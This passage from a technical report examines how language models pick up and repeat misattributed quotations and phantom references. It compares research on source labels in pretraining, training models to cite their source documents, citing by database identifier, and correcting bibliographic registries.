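Existing tools help with only part of this. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster and the cluster's size. A developer could use these labels to compare the bylines on all 150 versions of Lopez's story before choosing one. The labels would not help with the quotation lists, because those lists don't belong to any cluster.

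The third step is the hardest. Long identical passages are rarely independent, but Wang and colleagues point out that short ones may be. Quotations are especially hard to judge because everyone who quotes a sentence correctly uses the same words. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, as Simkin and Roychowdhury found with misprints. If 40 lists credit Plato with the line about war and also misspell the same word in another quotation, they probably have a common source. The credit to Plato alone is much weaker evidence, because two people could easily guess his name independently.

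Deduplication can miss pages that depend on the same source but are worded differently. A blogger who saw *Black Hawk Down* and a soldier who read MacArthur's speech may write completely different pages that attribute "Only the dead have seen the end of war" to Plato. Neither checked Plato's dialogues, and the film and the speech may both go back to the same mistake.

Survey statisticians have a rough way of discounting answers that are related. If $n$ pages have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they carry about as much information as

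$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent pages. With $\rho = 0.01$, the 300 lists count as about 75 witnesses, and against 40 independent pages for the right author, the wrong name has 65% of the support. With $\rho = 0.1$, they count as about 10, and its share is 20%. A small change in $\rho$ reverses the result, and nobody has measured it for quotations.

Even a good count would be awkward to use in training. On a page of 50 attributed quotations, some attributions are copied and some are not, so giving the whole page less weight would also weaken the correct ones. Since the training loss is a sum over tokens, a developer could instead reduce the weight of only the tokens in a doubtful name. Doing this for billions of pages would take a lot of computation, but it might be manageable for a few thousand widely quoted sayings.

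The most useful evidence comes from people who looked at the original. A page that places the line in Santayana's essay "Tipperary" gives the reader a source to check, which another list crediting Plato does not. A program that counted only pages with a checkable source would have far fewer statements to compare, and it would still have to verify the citations, because a chatbot can invent a page number.

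## Provenance: labelling, citing and checking sources

Deduplication programs compare the text of documents but not their sources. Most web corpora store each page's address, and library catalogues and other registries hold checked details of millions of works. Developers can use this provenance, the recorded history of a text, when they train a model or when the model answers. Publishers and readers can also use it to correct a mistake before more people copy it.

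### Labelling sources during training

If every quotation page in the training text began with its site's address, a model could in principle learn that some sites often name the wrong author, and rely on those sites less. Two early experiments with invented data made this seem plausible.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how much of the information each model stored. When the models saw each fact 100 times, adding seven tokens of junk text for every useful one reduced the useful information they stored to about a twentieth. Putting the same special token before every useful biography reduced the loss from 20-fold to 2-fold, although the models had no other information about what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to starting every Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org". They did not measure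 which of two conflicting claims the models accepted.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested trust more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a Pythia model on statements such as "xyz Cleopatra", together with questions and answers about xyz. One random tag always preceded true statements and another false ones. They then trained the model on statements about new aliases, using both tags but no questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model's answers relied more on statements with the tag that had been reliable. The difference was small but persisted over 20 repetitions, and it was larger in larger models.

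However, when the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, so it had not simply learned to rely on one tag. The researchers could not explain this result. The effect also appeared only when the person's name came last. If quotations work the same way, a model might learn less about a site's reliability from a page that puts "Plato" in a heading above his supposed sayings than from one that puts his name after each saying.

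### Metadata conditioning

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried source labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. If $u$ is the domain and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens of the page, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid u, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

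The model learns to use the domain to predict the text, but not to predict the domain itself. The last 10% of training left out the domains so that the model would also work without them.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Ordinary training gave 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The score on one test, *TruthfulQA*, rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on more text reached 37.8%. Few of that test's questions concern authorship. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

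They then replaced every domain with a random string, and the average was again 56.7%. A random string has no reputation, so the labels seem to help mainly by grouping pages from the same site. The model could still have learned which groups were reliable, as models did in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, where the tags were also random strings. But labels describing a page's topic instead of its source gave 56.6%, which suggests that much of the benefit has little to do with provenance.

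Later studies found that labels help only in some settings. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. Adding each page's full URL raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% when each test question came with five worked examples, but only from 46.7% to 46.9% without examples. When they added a quality score to the URL, the gain disappeared. They also tried Gao and colleagues' method and found no improvement, though their data and tests differed from Gao's.

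Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that quality scores speed up training if they are detailed enough. A score in steps of a tenth of a point helped about as much as the page's URL did, while a score rounded to whole points had no effect. Using the URL and the detailed score together gave no lasting additional benefit.

Labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages whose grammar depended on five hidden choices. Some models saw labels that revealed these choices during training. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sequence, without labels, and checked whether it could complete it grammatically:

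| Labels in training | Correct after 5 tokens | Correct after 10 tokens | Correct after 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of the five choices | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five choices | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Models that had seen three or more labels inferred the grammar poorly from short texts, presumably because they had seldom needed to. This matters for attribution because a model asked "Who said this?" may have to infer from a single sentence what kind of text it comes from. The models trained on real web pages did not fail this badly, so the artificial languages probably exaggerate the problem.

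None of these studies tested whether labels make a model better at naming authors. Researchers could test this with invented sayings that one group of sites usually credits to the wrong author and another group credits to the right one. They could then check which author a model names for new sayings on which the two groups disagree.

### When the labels are wrong

When a website republishes a scraped page, the copy carries that website's URL, so a label based on the URL can name the wrong source. Even a correct URL is only weak evidence that a particular attribution on the page is accurate, since a newspaper can check its reporting carefully without checking the quotations in its opinion columns.

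Mistakes by trusted sources may be especially harmful. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made their tags less reliable, the model distinguished less between the trusted and distrusted tags. But when the tags were highly but not perfectly reliable, false statements with the trusted tag affected the model more than true statements with the distrusted one. A model could likewise give extra weight to a misattribution because it came from a museum.

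Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, show that a model can come to depend heavily on a reliable label. They trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the right answer. When they moved the label to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 97–100% of the time. Telling the models to ignore the label hardly helped. Without any label, the models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed this dependence.

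On a set of science questions, one model followed a misplaced label 95% of the time if the label had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time if it had been right half the time. These labels marked answers, not sources, so they are only loosely comparable to web addresses. The risk from a misleading address would be greatest in a search assistant that shows the model each page's address along with its text.

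The experiments on negation neglect showed that labelling a text as false doesn't solve the problem either. Slocum and colleagues also found that a warning in their synthetic documents weakened the models' belief in the false claims but did not prevent it. Labelling quotation sites as unreliable might therefore weaken their influence without removing it.

### Training a model to name its source

A model could also learn which document each fact came from and cite it without searching. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) developed a two-stage method for this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They created 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from parts of their surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

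The researchers first trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the documents, repeating each document's identifier after every sentence. They then trained it on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier. When they asked it about the other half, it answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and for 47.3% of those correct answers, its first choice of identifier was also right.

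Putting a document's identifier only at its end worked poorly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document and not to individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Keeping the identifier at the end and training the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it took less training compute, but it makes every answer longer.

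Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the approach on real documents, using their titles as identifiers. Adding the title to each passage was not enough, so they had other models write questions and answers about the documents. Some questions asked what a named document said, and others required an answer citing several documents. The table shows what share of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct.

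| Documents | Titles added to passages | With the extra questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Common Crawl pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Papers on arXiv | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| New invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

For Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a citation counted as correct if an automatic checker found that the document supported the claim. For the others, only the exact document the question came from counted, so some useful citations may have been marked wrong. Even so, about two thirds of the citations failed. The extra questions and answers contained seven times as many tokens as the documents.

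A model can store a document's title more easily than it can use it. In a test on the invented documents alone, the model gave the right title 95.2% of the time when it saw the whole document, but only 54.2% of the time when it saw just a question and its own answer. Citations were still improving when the researchers increased the extra text to 16 times the length of the documents, so more training would probably help. But their documents totalled only 390 million tokens, whereas commercial models learn from trillions. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) describes tracing a model's output to its data as still largely unsolved.

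A model that named its sources could help separate inherited errors from invented ones. If it credited the line about war to Plato and cited a quotation page that did the same, a reader could find the mistake there. But the model might have guessed Plato first and then cited a page that matched. Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in only one document, so their experiment doesn't show which page a model would cite if 300 pages credited Plato and 40 credited Santayana.

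It is also hard to check whether an answer came from the cited document. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that when a model had both learned a fact in training and received it in a document, existing methods for telling the two sources apart did little better than chance.

### Citing by identifier

A chatbot that can search doesn't need to remember a reference at all. It can choose a record from a database and leave the rest to an ordinary program:

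1. The program searches a fixed database, such as a library catalogue, and gives the model ten records labelled R1 to R10.
2. The model writes its answer and puts only a label, such as R4, wherever it cites something.
3. The program checks that each label belongs to one of the ten records. If not, it removes the citation or has the model try again.
4. The program replaces the label with the author, title, year and publisher from the record.

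When every reference the user sees is copied from a database record, the model cannot cite a non-existent work unless the database contains a record of one. The design ensures this regardless of how accurate the model is.

The method also prevents many garbled references. Topaz and colleagues found that models often name the wrong authors for a real work. A program that copied the author list from the record would avoid this mistake if the record was correct and the model had chosen the right work.

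The program should accept only identifiers from the search it has just run. Checking only that an identifier exists would be too weak, because PubMed numbers are mostly consecutive and a number with one wrong digit usually belongs to another article.

A developer can also prevent the model from producing an invalid label in the first place. Let $V$ be the set of valid labels, and suppose that each label is one token. The program sets the probability of everything else to zero and rescales the rest:

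$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{y \in V} p(y)} \quad \text{for } x \text{ in } V.$$

Restricting a model's output to a list of records can turn a very weak preference into a confident choice. Suppose none of three records fits, and the model gives R1, R2 and R3 probabilities of 0.0006, 0.0002 and 0.0002. After these are rescaled to sum to 1, R1 has a probability of 60%. The allowed outputs should therefore include "none of these".

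Khalifa et al. and Huang et al. both restricted their models to existing identifiers. This prevented the models from citing non-existent documents, but they still often cited the wrong one, which shows that a valid identifier does not guarantee a relevant source. The models had to choose from memory among thousands of documents, so a model choosing from ten records shown to it should do better.

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find, with a search tool, the work that a passage from a scientific paper originally cited. They collected 7,607 examples from computer science for this task. Their measure treats the original author's citation as the right answer, although they acknowledge that this is only a proxy for faithful attribution. If the author had copied an unsuitable reference from another paper, a model that found a better source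 would be marked wrong.

Even if the model chooses a suitable record, it can make a false claim about the work. It could cite Santayana's *Soliloquies in England*, with correct bibliographic details, for an opinion that appears nowhere in the book. To catch this, a second program would have to compare the claim with the text of the work, but many databases hold only a title and an abstract for each work.

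The content may also come from a source that the model doesn't cite. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a Reuters article and a text from an unknown source, and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. The unreliable text still influenced 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries and 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's, as graded by another model, though newer models may do better. If a system cited only Reuters for such a summary, readers would credit Reuters with claims it had not made.

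The system reproduces errors in its database. If the database included Google Scholar's entry for "Education governance and datafication", the program could print a reference to Williamson's non-existent article. If it included quotation sites, the model could attribute a quotation to Plato wrongly and cite a real page that makes the same mistake. A careful developer would leave both sources out, but the system would then miss real works that only they list.

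Finally, the program checks only what the model marks as a citation, so it misses an unlabelled attribution such as "As Plato wrote". A developer could require a label for every quotation and compare the name in the sentence with the author in the record. The comparison would catch a sentence that names Plato but cites Santayana's book.

### Correcting the record

Someone who finds a wrong attribution can try to have it corrected where others are likely to copy it. How easy this is depends on who controls the record:

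| Registry | What it records | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref | Authors, titles, dates and often references of scholarly works | The publisher that registered the work |
| ORCID | A researcher's works and employers | The researcher, or the organisation that added the entry |
| Wikidata | Statements about people, works and many other things | Almost anyone |

Crossref issues DOIs, the permanent identifiers that most large journals use, and has more than 150 million records. A reader can report a mistake in a record, but the publisher has to fix it. ORCID, which gives researchers their own identifiers, still covers only a minority of authorships. Neither is much help with an old saying by someone who never published in a journal.

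Wikidata, a free database run by the organisation behind Wikipedia, has more than 100 million entries. Editors can mark a false statement as "deprecated" and give the reason instead of deleting it, so someone who later finds the same mistake elsewhere can see that editors have already rejected it. But a program that ignores the mark will treat the statement as true.

Content credentials are signed data about a file's history, which can show who made an image, which software they used and how they edited it. Adobe's software, some cameras and phones, and several image generators can add them. The signature shows whether someone has changed the file since it was signed, but not whether the signed information is true, so a poster that credits Plato with Santayana's line could have valid credentials. The system is mainly for images, audio and video, and copying a poster's words into a web page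 does not copy its credentials.

Dataset description formats cover whole collections. Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, gives a dataset's licence, files and structure in machine-readable form. Hugging Face and Kaggle generate such descriptions for many of the datasets they host. But if a site lists the wrong licence, as Mahari and colleagues often found, the description will repeat it. The format also doesn't require an author's name for each text.

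Disclosure rules are even less detailed. As Huang and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, requires developers to name their main public datasets and list the web domains from which they collected the most text, generally the top 10%. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

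Such a summary could show that a model was trained on a particular quotation site, but not which of the site's pages were included or who was credited on them. Researchers could use it to decide where to look for an inherited error, but they would still need the training text to find it.

### Whether a correction reaches the model

Correcting a record doesn't change a model already trained on the old version, because the model's weights stay the same until its developer trains it further. A chatbot with search can use the corrected record as soon as the search index includes it, but may still repeat the old mistake when it answers without searching.

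Future models may not learn the correction either, because old copies remain on the web. If 300 pages name the wrong author of a poem and 40 name the right one, correcting the page where the mistake began lowers the wrong name's share of pages only from 88.2% to 87.9%. Correcting it early would have helped far more, because that could have prevented many of the copies. Cheng and colleagues found that old copies of Wikipedia pages persist in the same way.

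A developer who learns of a specific mistake could correct or remove the pages that contain it before training the next model. The developer would first have to find those pages, and the searches described here for tracing an answer to its training text would miss many copies that are worded differently. No study has followed a corrected attribution from a registry through a new crawl and into a later model.

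### Comparing costs and evidence

The four approaches act on different parts of the route from an author's mistake to a chatbot's answer:

| Approach | Where it acts | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Training | Very little if the corpus stores addresses | Mixed gains on general tests, none measured for authorship |
| Naming the training document | Training and answering | Large amounts of extra training text | Works partly in small experiments, but most citations of real documents are wrong |
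| Citing by identifier | Answering | A search and a longer prompt for each question | Rules out phantom references by design if the database has none |
| Correcting the record | Before training, or through search | People's time | Can stop new copies, but no test of its effect on models |

These methods burden different people. To add source labels or document identifiers, a developer has to train a model again. Citing by identifier works with an existing model but adds computation to every question. Huang and colleagues estimate that one retrieval method needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question as their own, which answers from memory. Librarians, publishers and researchers do most of the work of correcting records, and Porter's estimates for author profiles suggest there is a lot to correct.

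Citing by identifier is the best choice for a developer who wants to stop a chatbot from inventing references, because it doesn't depend on the model's memory. It also means that if a publisher fixes an author's name in Crossref and the chatbot copies its references from there, the next answer can have the right name, even if the model's weights still contain the wrong one.
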